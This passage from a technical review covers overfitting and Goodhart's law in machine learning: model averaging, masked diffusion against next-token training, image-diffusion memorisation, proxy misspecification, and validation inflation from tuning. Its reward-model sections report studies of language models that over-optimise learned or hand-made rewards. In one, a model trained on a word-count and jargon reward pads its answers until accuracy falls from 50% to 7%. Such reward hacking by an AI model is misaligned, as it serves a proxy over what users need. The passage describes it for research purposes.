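### What averaging several models removes

Yang and colleagues also trained several models on the same text and averaged their outputs. This reduced the late rise in validation loss and moved the minimum to a later epoch. Their theory explains why for squared error. Let $C_{\text{self}}$ be one model's expected squared error, and $C_{\text{cross}}$ the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. The average of $E$ models then has an expected error of

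$$C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{E}.$$

If $C_{\text{self}}$ is 0.5 and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.3, one model has an error of 0.5 and four models combined have an error of 0.35. Adding more models cannot reduce the error below 0.3, because that part comes from what the models have in common, including their training data.

Yang and colleagues solved this for random-feature models with as many parameters as examples, the setting of the double-descent peak. Even with noiseless labels, a single model's error eventually grew, and all of the growth was in the part that averaging models reduces. Language models behaved similarly: four models of 85 million parameters had a validation loss 0.16 nats lower than one model with the same total number of parameters. The theory doesn't predict how large this improvement is, because it leaves out how transformers learn their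 features.

### Next-token prediction and masked diffusion

A transformer can also learn by masked diffusion. For each training text, the procedure draws a masking rate $r$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $r$, and trains the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in step by step.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 next-token models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million tokens, for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best next-token model had a validation loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs. No diffusion run showed any sign of overfitting.

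Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, warns that these two losses measure different tasks and are not directly comparable. A diffusion model's loss is an upper bound on the quantity that the next-token loss measures exactly, so 3.55 may understate how well the diffusion model did. The diffusion models also scored higher on most language tests.

The 50 epochs for next-token training are well above the 6 to 21 that Yang and colleagues found with the same amount of text. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Prabhudesai and colleagues used weight decay. They also fitted the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The best number of epochs therefore depends on the whole training recipe, not just on the use of a transformer.

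In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) kept the architecture fixed and varied the training objective and how often the text repeated. They trained a 470-million-parameter transformer on 32 billion tokens in total, counting repeats, using next-token prediction, diffusion or a mixture of the two. Next-token training began to overfit at around 32 repetitions, while pure diffusion did not overfit even at 128. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, next-token models averaged 26.1 without repetition and 9.4 with 128 repetitions. The best mixed models averaged 26.9 and 19.1. More repetition meant less distinct text, which would lower any model's score, but the mixed models had the same text and their scores fell less than half as much. At 128 repetitions, the best mixture used next-token prediction for an eighth of its training, or about 16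 passes over the text.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for diffusion on limited text in both dense transformers and sparse ones, which use only some of their parameters for each token (*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*). In these experiments, the training objective affected overfitting much more than the architecture did.

Diffusion tolerates repeated data better than next-token training does, but it learns more slowly. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that after one epoch its loss was 10.65, against 7.07 for next-token training. They estimate that doubling the distinct text multiplies the computation diffusion needs to catch up by about 4.5.

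### Why random masking slows memorisation

In next-token training, each token always appears after the same preceding text. If a few unusual words identify the passage, the model can learn to recognise them and recall what follows. Masking often hides some of those words. The diffusion loss weights each hidden token by $1/r$, which exactly offsets the chance $r$ of hiding it, so every masking rate counts equally. The weighted share of predictions in which $k$ particular other tokens are all visible is therefore

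$$\int_0^1 (1-r)^k\,dr = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

An eight-word cue is complete in only one prediction out of nine. To do well on the other eight predictions, the model needs patterns that work with partial context, and these are more likely to hold in new text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proves a similar result for next-token training with masked inputs, in a simplified model where each sequence has one part that only identifies it and another that carries general patterns. Without masking, training can rely almost entirely on the identifying part. Masking shifts training towards the general part, and the benefit grows with model size.

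Masking only delays memorisation, because with a small dataset the tokens left visible are enough to identify the training example. In *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory*, Elgorni and Lucibello (2026) trained a masked diffusion model on subsets of CIFAR-10, treating each image as a sequence of 3,072 tokens. With small subsets, the model could accurately reconstruct a training image from 5% of its tokens. It also produced near-copies of training images when it started from a fully masked image, more often as the training set shrank.

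Researchers disagree about whether masking itself explains diffusion's advantage. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the advantage to the many orders in which a diffusion model learns to predict tokens. In their experiments, masking the inputs of next-token models did not improve validation loss, but training such models on 16 different token orders brought the loss close to that of diffusion. However, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that a next-token loss with diffusion-style masked inputs matched full diffusion almost exactly. Ni and colleagues found that input noise helped next-token training, but not enough to match diffusion.

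Chen and colleagues tested both ideas in one setting. Masking 15% of the input tokens lowered the minimum loss from 4.015 to 3.910 and delayed it from epoch 16 to epoch 28. Training on reversed text half the time reached the same loss at epoch 32. Since masking helped here, Prabhudesai and colleagues' negative result for it may reflect how they did it. They blocked the model's attention to the chosen tokens, while Chen and colleagues replaced them with a visible mask symbol.

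Replacing 15% of tokens with random ones worked better still, with a minimum of 3.841. Shin and Kim show that this kind of noise can reduce the harm from memorisation without reducing memorisation. They generated text from three random sources in which each token depends only on the one before it. On two of the sources, replacement cut the rise in validation loss by about 60%, but the models reproduced more training passages word for word (79% instead of 55% on one, and 56% instead of 40% on the other).

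Their explanation is that the model cannot be sure the preceding token is genuine. If it is genuine with probability $\alpha$, the best prediction is $\alpha P + (1-\alpha)\pi$, where $P$ is the true distribution of the token that follows it and $\pi$ is the average frequency of each token. This makes predictions less extreme, which reduces the loss from confident mistakes on new text. A mask symbol is easy to recognise, so masking doesn't make predictions from genuine tokens less extreme.

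### Image diffusion models

Most image diffusion models learn to remove random noise from pictures. For them, fitting the training data perfectly means copying it. Suppose the training images are $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ and the noise has standard deviation $s$. The denoiser with the lowest possible training loss, averaged over all possible noise, returns

$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_i \xi_i\, e^{-\|x-\xi_i\|^2/2s^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-\xi_i\|^2/2s^2}},$$

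a weighted average of the training images in which the closest ones count most. As the noise shrinks, the average approaches the nearest training image, so a generator that uses this denoiser ends at one of the pictures it was trained on.

Useful models avoid this by stopping training well short of the minimum. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that the training time needed to produce good images did not depend on the number of training images, while the training time before copying began grew in proportion to that number. Doubling the number of images therefore doubles the number of updates before copying begins, but leaves the number of epochs about the same if the batch size stays fixed. Above a certain number of images, which depends on the model, overfitting disappeared even with unlimited training.

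*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) links the harm from overfitting to the number of noisy versions of each image used in training. With one version per image, the task resembles ordinary regression, where overfitting can be benign, but in practice training uses many versions, and overfitting is then harmful. The paper also cites a proof that a diffusion model cannot both overfit and generalise well unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

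Masking also delays the damage from long training in diffusion models, but only at a high masking rate. On 10,000 celebrity photographs, *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) reports that long training diverged severely with no masking and with 50% masking. With 98% masking, training was much more stable, and the generated images were further from their nearest training images without a loss of quality.

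### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training aims to protect an image classifier against small, deliberate changes to its input. At each step, it searches for the change that raises the loss most, within a size limit $\epsilon$, and then trains on the altered image:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that error on altered test images fell at first and then rose substantially, while error on altered training images kept falling. This happened on four image datasets, including ImageNet. Stopping training early matched the gains of almost every improved method published up to then. In runs like these, accuracy on unaltered test images typically keeps improving while accuracy on altered ones falls, so a network can get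 worse on one objective while still improving on another.

Rice and colleagues found that data augmentation and other standard remedies, used alone, didn't do much better than early stopping. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, later got a clear benefit from augmentation by combining it with averaging the network's weights over the course of training.

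### Data reuse, onset and harm

Shin and Kim's experiment with generated text gives the cleanest evidence that reusing data causes the decline. They trained the same network, with the same recipe and number of updates, on either 2 million tokens, repeated about 65 times, or 140 million tokens, for less than one full pass. After reaching its minimum, validation loss rose by 2.0 to 5.4 nats with the repeated text and by at most 0.004 nats with the larger dataset.

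A gap between loss on seen and unseen data usually appears once training reuses data. But when Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of text many times in a row, the gap almost disappeared, even though held-out loss was much higher than with ordinary epochs.

The harm from overfitting ranges from none to leaving a model worse than it was before training. On the least predictable of Shin and Kim's generated sources, the lowest possible loss is 6.81 nats, and giving all 1,025 tokens equal probability gives a loss of 6.93. There was almost nothing to learn, but the network memorised its sample and ended at about 12.3. This is the strong form of the decline, and it appeared where the gradient-flow calculation predicts it, when there is far more noise than signal. The larger Korean model ended at 7.6 nats, compared with 11.1 for equal probabilities, so it had lost much of what it learned but was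 still far better than an untrained model.

Task performance can begin to worsen later than these cross-entropy losses. In the next-token run in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, validation loss began to rise at around 10,000 steps, but task scores began to fall only at around 30,000. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) continued training a language model on 100 million tokens of maths, and its accuracy on maths problems peaked near 50 epochs and then dropped sharply. The rise in loss came from tokens that were hard for the original model to predict, while loss on the easy ones stayed near zero.

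The kind of text also affects how much loss rises, though not in a consistent direction. In Chai and Xiong's runs with 59 million parameters and 200 million tokens, loss on computer code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum after 16 epochs, while loss on books did not rise. In Shin and Kim's runs, with a larger model and far less data, loss on code rose less than half as much as loss on Korean web text.

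Most of the language-model runs that showed no decline were still improving, or had only levelled off, when they ended. This applies to the books, to Chai and Xiong's smallest models and to masked diffusion at 500 epochs. Longer training might still have made any of them worse. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's large convolutional networks are stronger evidence against a universal decline, because their test accuracy had not fallen even after they had fitted every random label.

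## Proxies that measure the wrong thing

The training losses in the earlier sections were right on average for any model fixed in advance. They were misleading only because the learner adapted to a finite sample. A proxy can also be wrong in a way that more data would not fix. Suppose a company chooses between chatbot answers by their average user rating, and users give 0.3 extra points for every additional hundred words, whether or not the words help. If single ratings vary by about 1 point, an average of 10 ratings has a sampling error of about 0.32. With 1,000 ratings the error falls to about 0.03, but an answer padded with a hundred useless words still gets 0.3 extra points.

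For a model or answer $f$, let $g(f)$ be the true objective, $\hat m(f)$ the proxy as measured on a finite sample, and $m(f)$ the value the proxy would have with unlimited data. Then

$$\hat m(f) - g(f) = \underbrace{\hat m(f) - m(f)}_{\text{finite-sample error}} + \underbrace{m(f) - g(f)}_{\text{misspecification}}.$$

More data reduces the finite-sample error that causes overfitting but doesn't correct the misspecification. With more ratings, the company gets better at finding both good answers and long ones.

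A misspecified proxy can make true value decline even without noise. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, gives an example in which the world has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and its true value is $x + y$. The proxy counts only happiness. Limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither feature can go below zero. Suppose the optimiser starts at $x = y = 3$ and cuts beauty only when it has to. True value rises from 6 to 6.58 while there are spare resources, then falls to 4.25, below where it started, as the optimiser cuts beauty to zero. From a start of $x = y = 2$, true value rises from 4 to 6 and then falls to 4.25, which is still above its starting value.

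Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often such declines occur. They used small decision problems, such as finding a route through a grid, in which the program is given all the rules and doesn't have to learn from a sample. For each true reward, they built proxies at a range of distances from it and optimised each proxy with increasing force. True reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They explain that, much as in Neth's example, improving the proxy also improves the goal until the optimiser reaches a constraint, and the best direction for the proxy along that constraint may lead away from the goal. They generated the rewards at random, so the 19.3% is not an estimate for proxies that people choose with care.

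### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can make it stop tracking the goal.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Is it overfitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses a favourable error | Reporting the strongest of 2,000 gene correlations | Yes, when the error comes from a finite sample |
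| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases where proxy and goal no longer go together | Answers grow far longer than any that raters judged | Partly |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy bypasses the goal | A teacher raises grades without teaching more | No |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | No |

Regressional failure is the optimiser's curse under another name, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable for any inexact measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its size in the simplest case. If the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the share of any advantage in the proxy that is real is

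$$\frac{\text{variance of the goal}}{\text{variance of the goal} + \text{variance of the noise}}.$$

When the true goal and the noise have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average 2 points above average on the goal. The gap between the two widens as the proxy score rises, but the expected goal value rises too. Regressional failure with normal noise therefore never lowers the expected goal value.

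Extremal failure overlaps with overfitting when someone learns the relationship between proxy and goal from too few observations. However, Manheim and Garrabrant's machine-learning example is underfitting, where a simple curve works in the observed range but fails outside it. Their category also includes cases where the learned relationship is correct in the observed range but the true relationship changes outside it. This is a form of distribution shift in which the optimiser causes the shift.

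Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is a score on a finite set of samples. This seems right. People sometimes call the two the same thing, but standard examples of Goodhart's law include people who set out to defeat the measure, and nothing in a training set does that. The earlier test with fresh cases from the same population can also tell overfitting from misspecification. An overfitted model's score drops on fresh cases, but new users would give the padded chatbot answers the same extra 0.3 points as before.

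### Cross-entropy against accuracy

The mildest mismatch is the one between cross-entropy and accuracy. Consider a two-class model that is right on 80% of new cases and always 80% confident. Its held-out loss is

$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 = 0.50.$$

The model computes its confidence from a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds, which here is $\ln 4$ for the predicted class. Doubling every logit squares the odds from 4 to 16, so confidence rises to 16/17, or 94%. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays at 80%. But the loss becomes $0.8 \times 0.061 + 0.2 \times 2.83$, or about 0.62, because each wrong answer now adds more to it. Tripling the original logits also leaves accuracy at 80% but raises the loss to 0.85, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that always assigns 50% to each class.

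Training pushes logits towards larger magnitudes. If the model gets every training case right, doubling the logits lowers its training loss from 0.22 to 0.06, and larger logits lower it further. The rise in held-out loss is ordinary overfitting. It matters to a hospital that uses the probabilities to decide whom to test, but not to a user who sees only the predicted class.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported this pattern in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. They found that the image classifiers of the time were usually overconfident. On one benchmark, test error fell from 29% to 27% over part of training while test cross-entropy rose. They corrected the confidence by dividing all logits by one number chosen on validation data, which doesn't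 change any predicted class.

OpenAI ran into a similar conflict in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but the team trained for 16 epochs because longer training improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. Overconfidence probably explains only part of this conflict. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts one person's exact wording, but a reader may be just as happy with different words.

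Cross-entropy can also rank a less accurate model higher, even with unlimited test data. A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has a loss of 0.69, so it ranks below a model that is right 80% of the time and has a loss of 0.50. Dividing the logits by a suitable number would lower the first model's loss to 0.33 and reverse the ranking.

### Learned reward models

Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers often train a proxy. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then optimise a language model, the *policy*, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an imperfect measure of helpfulness, both because it learns from a limited number of comparisons and because the people making them may favour padding or flattery.

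Measuring the damage from optimising against a proxy would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

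They measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

This is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy favours answers that used to be rare.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence has an exact formula. Rank every possible answer by proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction of the initial policy's answers that score lower. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. So

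$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)\right] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The best of 64 answers is only 3.2 nats from the initial policy, and the best of 1,000 is 5.9. OpenAI notes in an explanation of the method that the formula is exact only if no two answers tie. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats by picking the best answer would take about 60,000 answers.

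Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gain over the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

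By these formulas, the gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 samples. The gain would reach zero at about 200 billion samples, so in practice best-of-$n$ can decline but is unlikely to end up worse than no optimisation. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

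Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, and training on more comparisons also improved gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training a proxy for four epochs instead of one did not change the gold score, but one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially. Policy size mattered little, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

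Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional failure and the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal failure, since optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike those the proxy learned from. On this view, developers can reduce the $\beta$ term by collecting comparisons of the policy's new answers and retraining the proxy. If they do this $k$ times at equal intervals, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round.

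The experiment includes only some of the ways a reward model can be wrong. The same gold model produced the labels and scored the results, so the labels could not differ from the goal. All the error came from the proxy's limited data and size, which makes this decline closer to overfitting than to the padded chatbot answers. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the mismatch between what raters choose and what people really want.

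A similar curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The formula developed for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

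Developers usually subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like early stopping. The policy stopped sooner on the same curve, with no better gold score at a given KL, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Stopping sooner can still be valuable. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output in summarisation models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Runs with the KL penalty stayed stable, while those with the bonus often over-optimised, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at much lower learning rates. They ran each setting only once.

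### How much optimisation a set of comparisons supports

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they argue, the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

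They derive it from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within $K$ nats of its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, by an argument related to the information bounds on selection bias given earlier. The data impose a separate limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about the others, so the best anyone can do is pick the best of those $2M$. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

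$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

If one answer in a thousand is relevant, the bound reaches the limit set by 300,000 comparisons at a KL divergence of 6.4 nats, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 1,600 answers. A larger KL budget cannot raise the bound further.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

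The experiments strongly support slow, logarithmic growth, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same test. The square root's advantage was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. Under both forms, further growth requires much more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

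The formula also describes only the maximum gain the data can support, so it levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. It does not predict how much a policy loses when it is optimised too far. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### A run in which the proxy had no sampling error

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately poor reward. The reward counted words, legal jargon and case citations, and ignored whether the answer was right. A program can compute these counts exactly, so all of the proxy's error was misspecification rather than finite-sample error.

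During training, the average proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. The reward kept increasing with length beyond the 256-token limit, so responses grew until they reached the limit and left no room for the answer line at the end. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Running the model with a higher limit would help settle this.

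Of the roughly 35 responses that contained an answer, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% before training, but the sample is too small to show an improvement. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell, but the model answered only five and got one right.

The size of the decline depends on how one scores a missing answer. Accuracy counts it as an error, but Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. That score stayed near zero throughout training, and on the 320 test questions it would have fallen only from about 0.10 to 0.03. The model started at chance, so it had little legal skill to lose, but it answered fewer questions after training, which a user would certainly notice.

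### When selection on a noisy proxy harms the goal

*Constructing Goodhart* notes that it is surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimising a nearly correct proxy is worse than not optimising. If the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise, selecting harder on the proxy still improves the goal under a wide range of assumptions. The exceptions depend on how quickly large errors become rare, which is described by the tails of the noise distribution.

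El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is an error independent of it. They select only the options with the highest values of $M$. If the goal and error are both normally distributed, the goal keeps improving as the selection gets stricter. If the goal is bounded and the error is exponentially distributed, the goal levels off. If the goal is bounded and large errors follow a power law, the goal improves at first, then falls back towards the average it had before any selection.

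The table compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. Quality is uniform between 0 and 1 in both cases. The light-tailed errors are normal, and the heavy-tailed errors follow a power law in which the chance of an error above $x$ is $(0.1/x)^3$ for $x \ge 0.1$. Both have a standard deviation of 0.087, so the proxy has a correlation of 0.96 with quality in both cases.

| Options kept | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, power-law errors |
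|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 8% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 560 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 850,000 | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Checking the proxy on ordinary options, or on the top 8%, would show almost no difference between the two kinds of error. In the bottom row, every option has a measured score of at least 10. To score 10, a perfect option needs an error of 9 and a worthless one needs an error of 10. With power-law errors, the smaller error is only 1.37 times as likely, so a score of 10 is almost no evidence of quality. Normal errors become rare so quickly as they get larger that even a small advantage in quality makes a very high score much more likely.

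El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top options. This is a weaker claim than Sohl-Dickstein's, that the goal ends up worse than if one had done nothing. If the measure's errors are independent of the goal, selecting options above a threshold cannot lower the average value of the goal, because a better option is always at least as likely to pass. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors do depend on the goal, with heavier tails for worse options. The average error is zero at every level of the goal, yet stricter selection makes the goal worse without limit.

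*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the tail condition to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true objective without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no real improvement in the true objective. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally gives an answer with a huge error. If it gives answers with scores above $t$ with probability $c/t$, they add about $c$ to its average reward, and the KL divergence required shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

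Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and future reward models may differ. If Gao and colleagues' reward models were similar, heavy tails can't explain why their gold scores fell. The more likely cause is that the errors depended on the answers, as extremal failure implies.

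Ordinary training breaks the independence assumption too. Take one direction from the gradient-flow calculation, with a spread of 1 in both the sample and the population. Let $w$ be the true weight, $w + e$ the least-squares estimate and $b$ the current weight. Leaving out constants and changing signs so that higher is better, the goal is $-(b-w)^2$ and the training score is

$$-(b-w)^2 + 2e(b-w).$$

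The discrepancy $2e(b-w)$ grows in size as $b$ moves away from the true weight $w$, so the worst models have the largest errors, both positive and negative. Training ends at $b = w + e$, where the training score is $e^2$ higher than at the true weight and the goal is $e^2$ lower. As in the severe decline described earlier, the trained model can be worse than the untrained one, even if $e$ comes from a light-tailed distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that it is not yet clear how to use their analysis to predict overfitting, and one of the obstacles is that the discrepancy depends on the model's distance from the true weight.

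## How validation scores separate from test scores during tuning

A validation score can mislead even when it measures exactly what users want, on cases from the right population that no model trained on. The score is right on average for a model fixed in advance, but too high on average for a model that someone picked because of its score. The selection argument given earlier for training explains why.

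Suppose a team compares 100 models, all truly 80% accurate, and scores each on 1,000 cases, with errors that are independent between models. A single score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} = 1.26 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Suppose 100 models each have a true accuracy of 80%, and their scores on 1,000 validation cases vary independently. The highest of 100 independent normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best model's validation score would average about 83.2%. On 1,000 fresh cases, the same model would average 80%. This inflation depends only weakly on the number of models, since the best score would average 81.9% with 10 models and 84.1% with 1,000. The number of cases matters more, and with 10,000 validation cases the best of 100 models would average 81.0%.

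Candidates in a real search tend to be similar, which shrinks the inflation. If all of them find the same cases hard, an unlucky validation set lowers all their scores together. That shared error doesn't affect which model wins, and it averages zero. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, only the remaining part of the error can favour one model over another, and the inflation becomes

$$3.2\,\sqrt{1-\rho} \text{ points}.$$

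When two models each have 80% accuracy and make errors independently, one is right and the other wrong on 32% of cases. If this happens on only 3.2% of cases for any two models, the correlation between their errors is 0.9, and the best validation score is about 81.0%.

Tuning can still find a better model when the winning score is inflated. Suppose the 100 models differ in true accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.26 points around 80%, the same as the noise in an independent score. The winner's score then averages about 84.5%. On average, half of its lead over 80% reflects higher true accuracy, so its true accuracy averages 82.2%. That is 2.2 points below its score and about 0.9 points below the best model in the pool, but 2.2 points above a model picked at random.

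When samples are small, tuning can make validation scores much better than test scores. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, collect three published cases. In one, a search produced a classifier of sonar signals with 3% error in cross-validation (explained below) and 25% on test data. In another, tuning on 64 validation cases gave a validation error of about 4% and a test error of about 20%. In the third, the labels were random, so every classifier had a true error of 50%, but the best of 100,000 candidates had a measured error of 16.8% on average.

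### Searches that people don't count

Keeping the best checkpoint of a training run is also a search. Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, point out that $N$ runs with $q$ checkpoints each give $N \times q$ chances to find a lucky score. If the error in each score has scale $s$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average inflation of the winner is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\ln(Nq)}.$$

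For the 100 models above, this limit is 3.8 points, compared with an actual inflation of 3.2. The formula gives an upper limit, although Pintelas and Livieris take it to show that inflation grows at least this fast. Saving 50 checkpoints from each run would raise the limit to 5.2. Neighbouring checkpoints make nearly the same predictions, however, so 50 of them probably add much less inflation than 50 separate models would. Pintelas and Livieris also warn about ensembles, which combine several models' predictions. Adding members one at a time, each chosen for the largest improvement in validation loss, repeats the selection at every step.

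Analysts also tune by hand. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) discusses data preparation choices, such as how to fill in missing values or whether to take logarithms. An analyst who tries several options and keeps the one that scores best has tuned a hyperparameter, often without realising it.

### Overtuning, meta-overfitting and test regret

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give separate definitions for an inflated score and a bad choice. A search tries configurations $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_T$, where each configuration is one setting of all the hyperparameters. Let $V(c)$ be the validation error of a configuration and $E(c)$ the true error of the model it produces. The incumbent $c^*_t$ is the configuration with the lowest validation error among the first $t$. At step $t$,

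$$\text{meta-overfitting} = E(c^*_t) - V(c^*_t),$$

$$\text{overtuning} = E(c^*_t) - \min_{s \le t} E(c^*_s),$$

$$\text{test regret} = E(c^*_t) - \min_{s \le t} E(c_s).$$

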